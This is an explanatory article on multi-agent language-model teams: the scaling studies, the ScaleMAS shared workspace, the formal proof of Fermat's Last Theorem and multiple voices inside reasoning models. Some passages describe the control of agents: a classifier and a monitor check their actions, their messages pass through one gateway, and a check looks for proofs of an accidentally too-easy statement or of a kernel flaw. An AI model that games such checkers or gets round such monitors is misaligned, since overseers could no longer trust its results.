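The study is best known for the rule of thumb that more agents rarely help once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of a set of tasks. On SWE-bench, for example, GPT-5 nano solved 5 percent of the problems alone and 25 to 35 percent in teams, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 70 percent alone and 30 to 55 percent in teams.

The figure of 45 percent comes from an equation that predicts success from 19 terms, including the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. According to the equation, adding agents helps as long as

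0.040 − 0.236 × b > 0

where b is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The two sides balance at b = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45 percent.

They tested the rule on 16 combinations of model and benchmark from SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, and it held in 94 percent of them. If each model alone is compared with its best team, the only exception is GPT-5 on SWE-bench, which rose from 65 to 70 percent with a decentralised team, a difference of one task. But three of the nine gains below the threshold were also single tasks, and the best of four teams will often come out slightly ahead by luck. Above the threshold, luck has the opposite effect, because a model that happened to do well alone on 20 tasks will probably look worse in a team.

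The exact threshold is very uncertain. The 0.040 estimate has a confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could move the threshold from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The 0.236 estimate is also uncertain, because results from the same benchmark tend to resemble each other and there were only six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, its p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105, so it was no longer statistically significant.

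The single agent's success rate was the term that remained significant. Its coefficient is positive, which mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for a team too. Kim and colleagues instead take the result as confirmation that the benefit of using a team disappears as the single agent's success rate rises.

Some of the benchmark averages also don't fit the threshold. On Workbench, a decentralised team improved on a single agent that was already above the threshold, at 62.9 percent. On Terminal-Bench, three of the four kinds of team did worse than the single agent, even though it was well below the threshold. These exceptions support the description of the threshold in the journal version's abstract as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

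### A modest equation that usually picks the right team

The equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37 percent of the variation in success among configurations it was not fitted to. A much simpler equation with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The detailed measurements of overhead, messages and error amplification therefore add very little predictive accuracy.

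Yet the equation chose the best arrangement for 87 percent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 percent for a random choice and 54 percent for a rule based on the model's ability alone. It can choose well even when its predicted scores are inaccurate, because it only has to rank the arrangements correctly. If it predicts 50 percent for a team and 40 percent for a single agent, and they actually reach 30 and 20, both predictions are 20 points too high, but the team is still the right choice.

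The held-out configurations came from the same benchmarks as the others, so this was a fairly easy test. A harder test used three newer models, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3, on BrowseComp-Plus. The equation predicted that a hybrid team would work best for all three and was wrong each time. It also predicted that each model working alone would succeed 52 percent of the time, but the actual rates were 45, 36 and 34 percent.

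The first version of the study, with 180 configurations and four benchmarks, reported an R² of 0.513. Adding two benchmarks reduced this to 0.373. It also weakened another of the original headline findings, that using a team hurts performance most on tasks with many tools. Kim and colleagues now describe this as a direction in the data and not a confirmed effect. Given how much the fit dropped, the equation will probably change again if other kinds of task are added.

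### The price of dividing information

In most of these tasks, any agent could in principle have found everything itself. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, looked at what happens when each agent has only half of the information. They wrote 32 puzzles that one model can usually solve with all the facts, gave half of the facts to each of two copies, and let the copies exchange messages. The collaboration tax is

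score of one agent with all the facts − score of the pair

Pairs usually did worse than single agents, even though a pair could exchange up to 50 messages and a single agent wrote an answer and revised it only once. The weakest of the 11 models lost about half of their solo score when paired. Stronger models lost less, and two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did slightly better as pairs on constraint puzzles, such as fitting meetings into a timetable. Finding a path through a divided map was the hardest kind of puzzle for every model.

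On one such map, only one of two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could see the walls. That copy swapped rows and columns when it listed them, so a wall at (3,1) became a wall at (1,3). The second copy corrected some other coordinates but never questioned the list, and the two agreed on a route based on the wrong wall positions.

Sun and colleagues found four common faults in failed conversations: stating facts that neither agent had been given, not asking the partner for missing facts, not combining the two halves before deciding, and accepting an answer without working it out again. Two-thirds of the failures involved at least two of these. Adding a few sentences to the prompt to address all four recovered about 38 percent of the lost score, with no change to the models. This large improvement suggests that part of the loss comes from poor communication.

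Coding agents seem to have similar problems. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says that the best coding agents "lose nearly half their capability when paired up to share work". General ability may not be enough to fix this. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested eight models that were instructed to help others and lost nothing by doing so, and found that the more capable models were not reliably more cooperative.

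### Longer conversations

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a minimal design in which one to eight copies of a model take turns in a group chat for three rounds. Each copy reads everything written so far, and the first copy writes the answer at the end. Adding copies lowered accuracy for small models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, but for models about ten times as large, accuracy typically rose at first and then fell.

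The longer chat might have been the problem, so Li and colleagues added neutral filler until every team had the same amount of text to read. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B still rose from 61 percent with two agents to 73 percent with four, then fell to 65 percent with eight. The researchers used only 17 questions per subject and ran each three times, so the rise was six answers out of 51 and the fall was four. The general pattern is plausible because it appeared in several subjects and in a second kind of group chat, but the best team size for any one subject is mostly guesswork.

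The small models' results also complicate the 45 percent rule, by which weak models should gain the most from working in a team. GPT-5 nano did gain on SWE-bench. But a weak model has to be good enough to use what the others write, and the small models apparently couldn't do that in a long discussion of an algebra problem.

### A shared workspace for 128 agents

All of these teams pass messages from agent to agent or through an orchestrator. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, argue that this is why they scale badly, since each new member gives the others more to read. Their system, ScaleMAS, which they built at Meta, has no orchestrator and no direct messages. The agents coordinate through a shared workspace that works rather like a small web:

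1. An agent that has finished a piece of work publishes it, with a short rationale and references to any earlier entries it used.
2. Another agent searches the workspace and receives only a fixed number of results, however many entries there are.
3. It can open an entry's references, continue from there and publish its own result.

The search ranks an entry m for a query q by

s_m + Rel(q, m) / (highest Rel of any entry)

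where Rel measures how well the words match and s_m is a weight between 0 and 1. Every time a later entry cites m, its weight moves part of the way towards 1, and all weights decay over time. Entries that other agents keep building on therefore rise in the results. This ranking turned out to be very important. With eight agents on BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy fell from 60.0 to 40.8 percent when the search used word matching alone.

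With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 38.1 percent with one agent to 65.3 percent with 16. On a new test that asks agents to find contradictions planted in software manuals, it rose from 4.1 percent with one agent to 50.9 percent with 128, but the scoring favours large groups because it doesn't penalise false reports. On a test of computer-checked mathematical proofs, most of the improvement came from increasing the number of agents to 16, and the score then levelled off just below 60 percent.

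Qi and colleagues report that ScaleMAS beats other kinds of team and groups of unconnected agents at matched compute, but they report no results for a single agent given a whole team's compute. On BrowseComp-Plus, eight agents took about 5.4 times as many turns in total as one agent, so the missing comparison would give one agent its own workspace and about 5.4 times as many turns.

Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of communication. Four agents used the shared workspace, private workspaces that only their owners could read, or no workspace.

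| Four agents with | BrowseComp-Plus | Proofs | SWE-bench Verified | Contradictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared workspace | 55.1% | 42.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% |
| Private workspaces | 46.8% | 38.0% | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| No workspace | 38.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% | 8.1% |

On BrowseComp-Plus, about half of the 17-point gain came from having a good notebook, which a single agent could use too. The other half came from reading other agents' notes. In groups of eight, 24 percent of correct answers relied on a key document that the answering agent had never opened but knew about from those notes.

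The workspace also leaves an unusually good record for an overseer. The system rejects an entry unless the agent explains what each reference contributed, and nobody can edit or delete an entry afterwards. A person can therefore trace an answer back to the documents it depends on without reading everything that 128 agents wrote. However, the ranking relies on citations, which measure what agents found useful, so a mistake that convinces several copies of one model would gain weight and become easier for the other agents to find.

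### A fact about teams, or about these teams?

ScaleMAS is good evidence that the 45 percent threshold is largely specific to the designs that Kim and colleagues tested. Its four agents solved 68 percent of the SWE-bench problems without communicating, far above the threshold, and 80 percent when they shared their work. In the earlier study, no team design improved on the single agent's average on the same benchmark. The two studies used different models and harnesses, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but the gain in ScaleMAS would not have been possible if the threshold applied to all teams.

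A team gains from what its members can find separately, but it loses some of that gain when they share their findings. The single agent's success rate roughly indicates how much a team could gain, because an agent that already solves most tasks leaves little for others to add. It doesn't measure the loss, which depends on the task and on how the agents communicate.

Better models change both the score a single agent reaches and the threshold above which a team stops helping. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 scored 45 percent alone and 48 percent in its best team, while the two versions of Gemini 3 scored 36 and 34 percent alone and 50 and 48 percent in their best teams. So a model that improves on a fixed set of tasks will tend to need a team less. But Sun and colleagues found that stronger models also lose less when they have to cooperate, which would raise the threshold. None of these studies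 measured the threshold for successive generations of models in the same well-designed team, so whether it rises or falls is unknown. Developers also keep giving agents harder tasks, on which even the best single agent may start well below 45 percent.

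## Fermat's Last Theorem: a team of 1,000 agents on one proof

The teams in the previous section worked on tasks that a single agent could finish in minutes or hours. In 2026 Anthropic gave two teams a far larger job, writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no positive whole-number solutions when n is 3 or more. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, 129 pages long, in 1995. The first team, with dozens of agents, took 11 days, while the second, with 1,000 agents, took 28.7 hours.

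### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which is slow and can miss mistakes. Wiles first presented his proof in June 1993. Two months later a reviewer asked a question that exposed a serious gap, and Wiles spent a year closing it, at first alone and then with a former student.

**Formalisation** means rewriting a proof in a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean is the most popular such language among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Mitchell Taylor, 2026). Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof that P implies Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A small program called the kernel checks the types, much as other programming languages check that a function meant to return a number does not return text. An author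 can write "sorry" in place of a missing part of a proof, and Lean will compile the file but will not count the theorem as proved.

Formalisation is laborious because even the obvious steps must be written out in Lean, and a formal proof can rely only on results that somebody has already formalised. Many of these are in Mathlib, a library that the Lean community maintains, but Wiles's proof uses much mathematics that Mathlib did not contain. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has a five-year grant to formalise a modern version of the proof, but he had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s.

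The kernel checks a proof against its formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement is what the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, gives a version of Fermat's theorem that looks right but covers all natural numbers a, b and c. In Lean these include zero, which makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement but not any proof of it. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because an agent can prove it and the kernel will correctly approve a proof of the wrong thing.

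### Why the first attempts failed

Anthropic reports that the agents in its first attempts made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents also duplicated work, according to DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory that helped build the system Anthropic used next. The finished proof has about 30,000 theorems, far too many for one context window, so every agent depends on an outside record of what the others have proved and what is still missing.

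Ordinary shared files are a poor record of this kind. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prove2Me* that agents filling gaps in the same files interfere with each other, and that changing one file can force Lean to recompile every file that depends on it. Their platform gives each theorem a "card" with a formal statement that can't be changed later and a description in ordinary language, and it keeps proofs in separate files.

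An agent can prove a card outright or submit a **proof sketch**, which derives the statement from several smaller ones that may still be open. These smaller statements become cards too, and any agent can work on them. A card counts as proved if it has a complete proof or an accepted sketch whose cards are all proved. The cards form a graph in which each statement points to the statements it relies on. Agents can query the graph for open cards that are ready for work and search the descriptions for results to reuse.

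With Prove2Me, the agents finished between 7 and 17 August 2026, and Anthropic published the proof in September. The agents used about six billion output tokens and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the length of Mathlib. The final proof uses about 29,500 of the 30,300 theorems they proved. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally set priorities with remarks such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

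The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* presents the platform as the only difference between failure and success, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic's account makes. The successful run also had a new harness and started with work from the failed attempts, which supplied about 7 percent of the proof, not counting generated boilerplate. The platform is still the most likely explanation because it supplied what the agents had lost, but nobody ran the same agents from the same starting point with and without it.

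### One statement, from noon to 2:20

In Anthropic's log of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, readers can follow a single statement on the tenth day. The statement was about objects called new vectors and belonged to the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, one of the deep results behind Wiles's proof.

1. **Split.** The agents had divided the Langlands–Tunnell theorem into smaller statements. This one was holding up a card that belonged to another agent.
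2. **Claimed.** At noon one agent handed the statement to another, with a note that it would take "weeks".
3. **Proved.** The second agent derived the statement from a more abstract theorem and wrote a 7,300-line proof of that theorem. This went quickly because a proof it had written on Friday already contained most of the difficult part.
4. **Checked.** Prove2Me compiled the file and confirmed that the proof had exactly the type of the target statement, with no "sorry" and no new axioms. It accepted the proof at 2:16 pm, on the first try.
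5. **Merged.** The derivation was already in place, so the original statement now counted as proved. Four minutes later the card that had been waiting for it was proved too.

The agents were poor judges of how long their work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish proving Mazur's theorem, another major result, but they finished that evening. Anyone who used these estimates to decide when to check on the project would have checked too late.

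The agents were better at catching each other's mistakes. Other agents usually checked that a new statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last morning, a reviewer approved a false lemma, but before anyone tried to prove it, a second agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about in words. All the agents ran on the same model, so their errors might have been correlated, but a counterexample is easy to verify once found. This makes it much harder for a mistaken majority to override a dissenter than in the debates described earlier.

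The theorem's own card changed to "proved" at 10:01 pm on the eleventh day, but the proof still needed a recheck. Prove2Me checks each card separately and assumes the cards below it are proved, so if card A relied on B and B relied on A, both could pass although neither had been proved. One of the agents explained this to an excited member of the staff within half an hour. The recheck had to recompile the whole graph from source and confirm that it contained no such loops. Two independent checking programs also approved the result.

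### A thousand agents with a database

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes Anthropic's second run, for which the company removed both Prove2Me and the researcher who had set priorities. One agent was the lead, or orchestrator, and the other 999 were helpers. The lead was instructed to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were told to expect work from the lead. The harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of how much time remained.

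The agents coordinated through two ordinary tools, a Postgres database and Git. They used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. Postgres can handle many agents writing at once, which a loose collection of text files cannot do reliably. Git is a system that programmers use to combine changes to shared code. Each statement now moved through a branch instead of the cards used in the first run. An agent claimed the statement in the database, wrote and checked a proof on its own branch, and asked to merge the branch into the main one, where a grader checked the proof again.

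Each agent also had its own virtual machine. When Anthropic had put 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

| | First run | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | 6 billion | 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 1.9 million |
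| Coordination | Prove2Me | Git and a database |
| Starting material | The goal, public libraries and some work from failed attempts | 60 statements, their definitions, a one-sentence sketch and 47 proved lemmas |

The first team took eleven days, or 264 hours, so the second was about nine times faster. The second team was also at least ten times as large, if "dozens" means fewer than 100. Its agents wrote about two million tokens each, while those in the first run must have averaged more than 60 million.

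The second team wrote about 70 million tokens an hour, only about three times the first team's 23 million, so each of its agents wrote at less than a third of the earlier rate. Some helpers may have spent much of their time waiting for Lean to compile or for the lead to assign them work. The second team used fewer tokens in total only because its proof was shorter. It used roughly 1,100 tokens for each finished line, compared with about 460 for the first team.

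None of this measures what teamwork adds, because the second team had a newer model and a better start. It ran on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, while the first team ran on an internal model comparable to Fable 5.1. Its 60 statements were the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it, so people had already divided the proof at the highest level. The 47 proved lemmas it was given came from the first run. A newer model with this material might have been much faster even with only fifty agents. Martin calls the run a "toy experiment".

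Nobody has compared the team with a single agent given the same tools and two billion tokens. An agent writing 100 tokens a second without a break would need about 230 days to produce that many. The team clearly saved time, which may be reason enough to use a team for work that divides this well. It is unknown whether the team also achieved something that a single agent could not, given enough time.

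### An older shared workspace: Hearsay-II

In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech, around a shared data structure they called a blackboard. About a dozen specialised programs read from it and wrote to it, and none needed information about which others existed. One might suggest syllables that fitted the sound, another words that fitted the syllables, and a third phrases that fitted the words. Suggestions could also go the other way, with a grammar program predicting the next word and another program comparing the prediction with the sound. Each guess had a rating, and a scheduler used the ratings to help choose which program to run next.

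The Fermat teams worked in much the same way. An agent that proved a lemma did not have to know who would use it, and agents worked both downwards, by splitting large statements, and upwards, by proving small ones. Singh complained that the programs in blackboard systems could rarely interpret each other's entries. This problem largely disappears with 1,000 copies of one language model, all able to read English and Lean.

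Entries in Hearsay-II were guesses, and a promising one could turn out to be wrong when later words arrived. An accepted Lean proof does not become less certain as the project grows, so agents can build on it without rereading it. This is a stronger basis for trust than citations from other agents, which raise an entry's ranking in ScaleMAS. The notes and plans in the Fermat database had no such guarantee, and some were unreliable, including the mistaken estimates of "weeks".

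### A textbook and a compiler

Two earlier projects in 2026 used similar methods with weaker models, and their problems help explain what the Fermat teams needed. In March, *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 had formalised a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages in a week. The agents proved all 340 target theorems and definitions in 130,000 lines of Lean, for roughly $100,000.

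The project used 30,000 agents over the week, each of which did one limited job and stopped. Nearly half were reviewers, which checked either the mathematics or the quality of the code. Only about one in five of the rest produced a change that reached the main branch. Many of the others stopped when the researchers restarted the system, and some 4,700 reported that they could not proceed until other work was finished. Gloeckle and colleagues concluded that a dependency graph should decide which agents to start. Their experience is independent evidence that Prove2Me's graph, which does this job, was a sensible remedy.

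All changes had to pass through a single queue before joining the main branch. The branch had often changed by the time an agent's work reached the front, so the agent had to revise it and queue again. Some agents gave up and filed reports about the problem. These reports caused the system to start more agents, which made the queue longer.

The most instructive failure involved the definition of an operation called the Bender–Knuth involution. The textbook takes five pages to define it, and two agents wrote different definitions, both wrong. Lean could not detect the errors because a definition is neither true nor false. Agents proved the lemmas that happened to hold for the wrong definitions. When a lemma failed, they left comments and counterexamples but did not look for the cause elsewhere in the project. The researchers stepped in a handful of times during the week, sometimes to have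 a separate agent investigate the whole project.

In February, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents wrote 100,000 lines in two weeks for just under $20,000. There was no orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by putting a text file in a shared folder, and if two agents tried to claim the same task, Git made the second agent pick another.

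This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, since each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, the operating system. That was one enormous task, so all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault lay somewhere in that selection. The agents now had different files to check, so they found different bugs.

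The compiler built a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor, but the project stalled soon afterwards. New features frequently broke old ones. The agents never got the compiler to generate compact enough 16-bit code, which one of the processors needs to start up, so it calls GCC for that part. Carlini tried hard to remove the remaining limitations and mostly failed, which he attributes to the limits of the model, Claude Opus 4.6.

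Carlini's work on the tests and Prove2Me's proof sketches both divided a large problem into pieces that agents could work on and check separately. This is fairly natural in mathematics, because a lemma has a precise statement and, once proved, stays proved. But a change to a compiler can pass its own test and still break something another agent finished earlier.

### A known proof

Buzzard compiled the first Fermat proof himself and confirmed that it was correct. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he writes that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new from it. He was already 99.9 percent sure of the theorem, and most number theorists are completely sure. He says the formal version "just faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and adds nothing".

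He was nonetheless excited by what it showed about the method. If agents can formalise thousands of pages in 11 days, they should soon be able to check new research as it appears and find papers that rely on arguments nobody has written down. The Next Web estimated that the tokens would cost about $300,000 at the public price of a comparable model. Buzzard's grant is £1 million, but it also pays for work that Anthropic did not attempt, such as a guide to the modern proof for human readers.

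The case is impressive but narrow evidence about general intelligence. The agents moved between algebra, geometry, number theory and analysis, and sometimes found their own way around an obstacle. But they also had a published proof to follow and a checker that could verify each step. AI has produced new mathematics elsewhere, and Anthropic contrasts the Fermat proof with recent work on the Riemann hypothesis. The two runs instead show that large teams can stay organised for days on a task of this kind. Most long projects, such as running a company or planning a city's transport, have no such checker, and a later section covers how teams behave without one.

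### Trusting 13 million lines that nobody has read

The first proof is too long for a person to read in a reasonable time, but nobody has to, because a program called comparator can check it. According to Lean's documentation, comparator takes a trusted statement and a proposed proof, builds the proof in an isolated environment, and replays it with Lean's kernel outside that environment. It also confirms that the proof is of the trusted statement. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the trusted statement is Mathlib's, which is short and familiar to many readers.

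A flaw in the kernel could still let a false proof through, and Lean's developers repaired one in 2026. Buzzard therefore asked an agent to find every line of the code that was neither a definition nor a proof. It found about 100, which he inspected and judged harmless. He considers it extremely unlikely that the agents exploited a flaw, partly because the code visibly develops the mathematics needed to prove the theorem.

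Other theorems are harder to trust in this way because their statements are long. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI, and in November 2026 Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of other projects in which only about 43 percent of proved statements faithfully expressed the original mathematics.

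Prove2Me limits how much people must read. Before a project opens, a person confirms the main theorem and each of its definitions and important milestones. Agents can then add any number of further lemmas. For people who do not know Lean, another agent translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original wording, and the person compares the two versions. This is a good use of people's time, but the translator is also a language model and could misread a statement in the same way as the agent that wrote it.

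A correct proof may also be of little use. Mathlib's reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code, and the library already has a backlog of about 3,000 proposed changes. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that a hurried attempt to formalise everything would waste resources and probably do lasting damage.

The kernel checks only the finished proof. It would accept a correct one even if an agent had broken into another computer while writing it, so Anthropic needed separate safeguards for the agents' behaviour. In the second run, the agents had no internet access, a classifier checked each command and file edit before it took effect, and a monitor reviewed every action afterwards. The virtual machines could reach the repository and the database only through a single gateway, so overseers could look for the agents' messages to each other in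 one place. Isolation had already failed in the Hugging Face incident, so it would not have been enough on its own.

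## Reasoning models: a society inside a single model

The Fermat teams consisted of many copies of a model that left notes for one another. A single copy working alone can also produce text that reads like a discussion, with questions, objections and changes of mind. If this text comes from something like a society within the model, one set of parameters may already contain much of what engineers build by assembling a team.

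A **reasoning model** is a language model that writes out its reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers become more likely.

### Counting voices

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models do well partly because they simulate an exchange between several perspectives. The paper calls this exchange a "society of thought" and cites Minsky's book as a precedent. (A different group ran the 260-configuration experiment.)

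The researchers gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and instruction following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four ordinary instruction-following models. Two of the ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, share base models with DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B respectively, so a difference within either pair is probably due to the later training.

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four conversational behaviours in each chain of thought: asking a question and answering it, shifting to another viewpoint, setting viewpoints against each other ("Wait, that can't be right"), and reconciling them. The table shows how much more often each behaviour appeared at least twice in a reasoning model's chain than in the related model's, after adjusting for the problem and text length.

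| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question and answer | +35 points | +46 points |
| Shift of viewpoint | +21 points | +38 points |
| Conflict | not listed | +29 points |
| Reconciliation | +19 points | +34 points |

Conflict, the behaviour most like debate, is not on the paper's list of significant increases for DeepSeek-R1. Most of these behaviours were more common on harder problems. On a hard organic chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 corrected itself with "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene", while DeepSeek-V3 went straight to a wrong answer.

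Gemini also estimated how many voices each chain contained. It filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire for each voice, described its expertise, and assigned each passage to a voice. In the chemistry problem it found five voices, including a sceptical checker. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", Gemini found seven voices, one of which objected to adding a word that wasn't in the original. It found only one voice in DeepSeek-V3's version.

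### One writer or several?

To test Gemini's accuracy, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from 1,196 public debates between people. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82 percent of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69 percent when there were four.

But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test can't show how often Gemini mistakes one person's words for several voices, which is the error that matters most here. A mathematician thinking aloud also asks questions, says "no, that's wrong" and tries something else. Gemini might well divide that monologue between a proposer and a critic. Gemini did find a single voice in DeepSeek-V3's text, but that is only mildly reassuring, because the text had so little self-correction.

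Even if the voices are distinct on the page, they are not parts in Minsky's sense. In Minsky's society, someone could disconnect Builder from Grasp and predict what the child could no longer do. The voices in a chain of thought share all their parameters, and each continues a text that contains everything the others have written, so none has private information, unlike the paired agents in the collaboration-tax puzzles. A playwright who writes an argument between two characters is still one person, although writing it may help the playwright think. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the chains are discussions among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

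### Turning up surprise

Counting behaviours cannot show that they improve the answers, so Kim and colleagues also intervened inside DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the internal activity at one layer into 32,768 features, each of which tends to be active in a recognisable kind of text. Feature 30939 is active on words such as "Oh!", when a speaker expresses surprise or realises something. About two-thirds of its occurrences are in conversation.

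The researchers strengthened the feature by changing the model's activity at every token:

h′ = h + s × d

where h is the original activity, d is the direction that corresponds to the feature, and s is the strength. The model then played Countdown, a puzzle in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

| Strength of the feature | Puzzles solved |
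| --- | --- |
| −10 | 23.8% |
| 0 (unchanged) | 27.1% |
| +10 | 54.8% |

Accuracy on the 1,024 puzzles doubled. All four conversational behaviours became more frequent, and the model checked its results against the target about six more times per puzzle. This is much better evidence of cause and effect than the counts, because the researchers changed only the feature.

The result may have more to do with surprise than with conversation. Strengthening random conversational features raised accuracy by only about four percentage points more than strengthening random non-conversational ones. Countdown also suits a model that keeps interrupting itself, because solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A model that writes "Oh!" and tries again will often succeed eventually. Kim and colleagues adjusted for length when they counted behaviours but not when they compared accuracy, so some of the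 gain may come from extra attempts.

Their own statistical model gives some reason to doubt this explanation. It attributes only about a fifth of the gain to checking, backtracking and two similar behaviors, and the rest to a direct effect of the feature. The mechanism of that direct effect is unknown.

Evans and colleagues, two of whom worked on the study, go further and write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" reasoning models' advantage on hard tasks. However, the intervention involved only one small model and one kind of puzzle. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the link between conversation and accuracy is a correlation.

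### Conversation without a reward for it

Kim and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown from the start. The reward was

0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × correct format

with nothing for conversation. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent, and questions and conflicts between viewpoints became more common. At step 40 the model listed combinations mechanically. By step 120 it was writing "Again no luck" and "Maybe we can try using negative numbers", and Gemini identified two voices. Reconciliation hardly increased, so the viewpoints mostly competed, and the model rarely combined them.

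In another experiment, the researchers first trained the model on 500 example solutions, written either as dialogues between two to four characters or as monologues with the same problems and answers. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the model that started with dialogues solved about 38 percent of puzzles, compared with 28 percent for the one that started with monologues. With Llama-3.2-3B, the gap grew to 40 percent versus 18 percent at step 150. The Qwen model trained without the example solutions eventually caught up with the one that started with dialogues.

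The dialogues may have helped by teaching the model to recover from mistakes, rather than by having several speakers. In the paper's sample dialogue, one character says "Wait, let me recalculate" after the group falls short of the target, while the sample monologue goes directly to the right answer and confirms it. If the other examples are similar, a monologue with the same mistakes and corrections might have worked equally well. Training a model on such monologues and comparing the results would show whether the number of voices matters.

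### Experts without a speciality

Many large language models contain sub-networks called experts, but these are not the voices. In a **mixture-of-experts** network, a layer contains many experts. A small router scores them for each token and sends the token through the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model with 384 experts, of which eight process each token. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token, which saves much computation.

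The router learns during training which experts to use, and its choices rarely match recognisable subjects such as chemistry or law. When Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious specialisation by topic. Each layer has its own router and experts, and neighbouring words in a sentence can go to different experts.

The societies-of-thought study also shows the distinction. Conversational behaviours increased more in QwQ-32B than in DeepSeek-R1, even though only DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts network.

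### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that can use ever more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually overtake systems built on researchers' own knowledge. One of his examples was speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and speech sounds. Hearsay-II's dozen specialised programs relied on that kind of knowledge.

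The same reasoning suggests that hand-built teams of agents are a temporary stage. Engineers find that a certain structure helps, such as a second agent that checks the first. Training that rewards correct answers then leads the model to check its own work, so the second agent's role is learned in the model's parameters and the separate agent becomes unnecessary. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives a small example. Users of models such as GPT-4 once added "let's think step by step" to their prompts, and better training made the phrase redundant.

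The experiments on Qwen-2.5-3B fit this argument, since the model began questioning itself without being rewarded for it. Tran and Kiela's results also fit, since a single agent with enough thinking tokens did about as well as a debate between agents. A model that already raises objections to its own work has less to gain from debating a copy of itself.

However, a model can absorb only structures that fit into one run. It can easily make a second attempt at a proof, but it cannot read a thousand web pages at once, because a single chain of thought proceeds one token at a time and has a limited context window.

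### What one prompt can start

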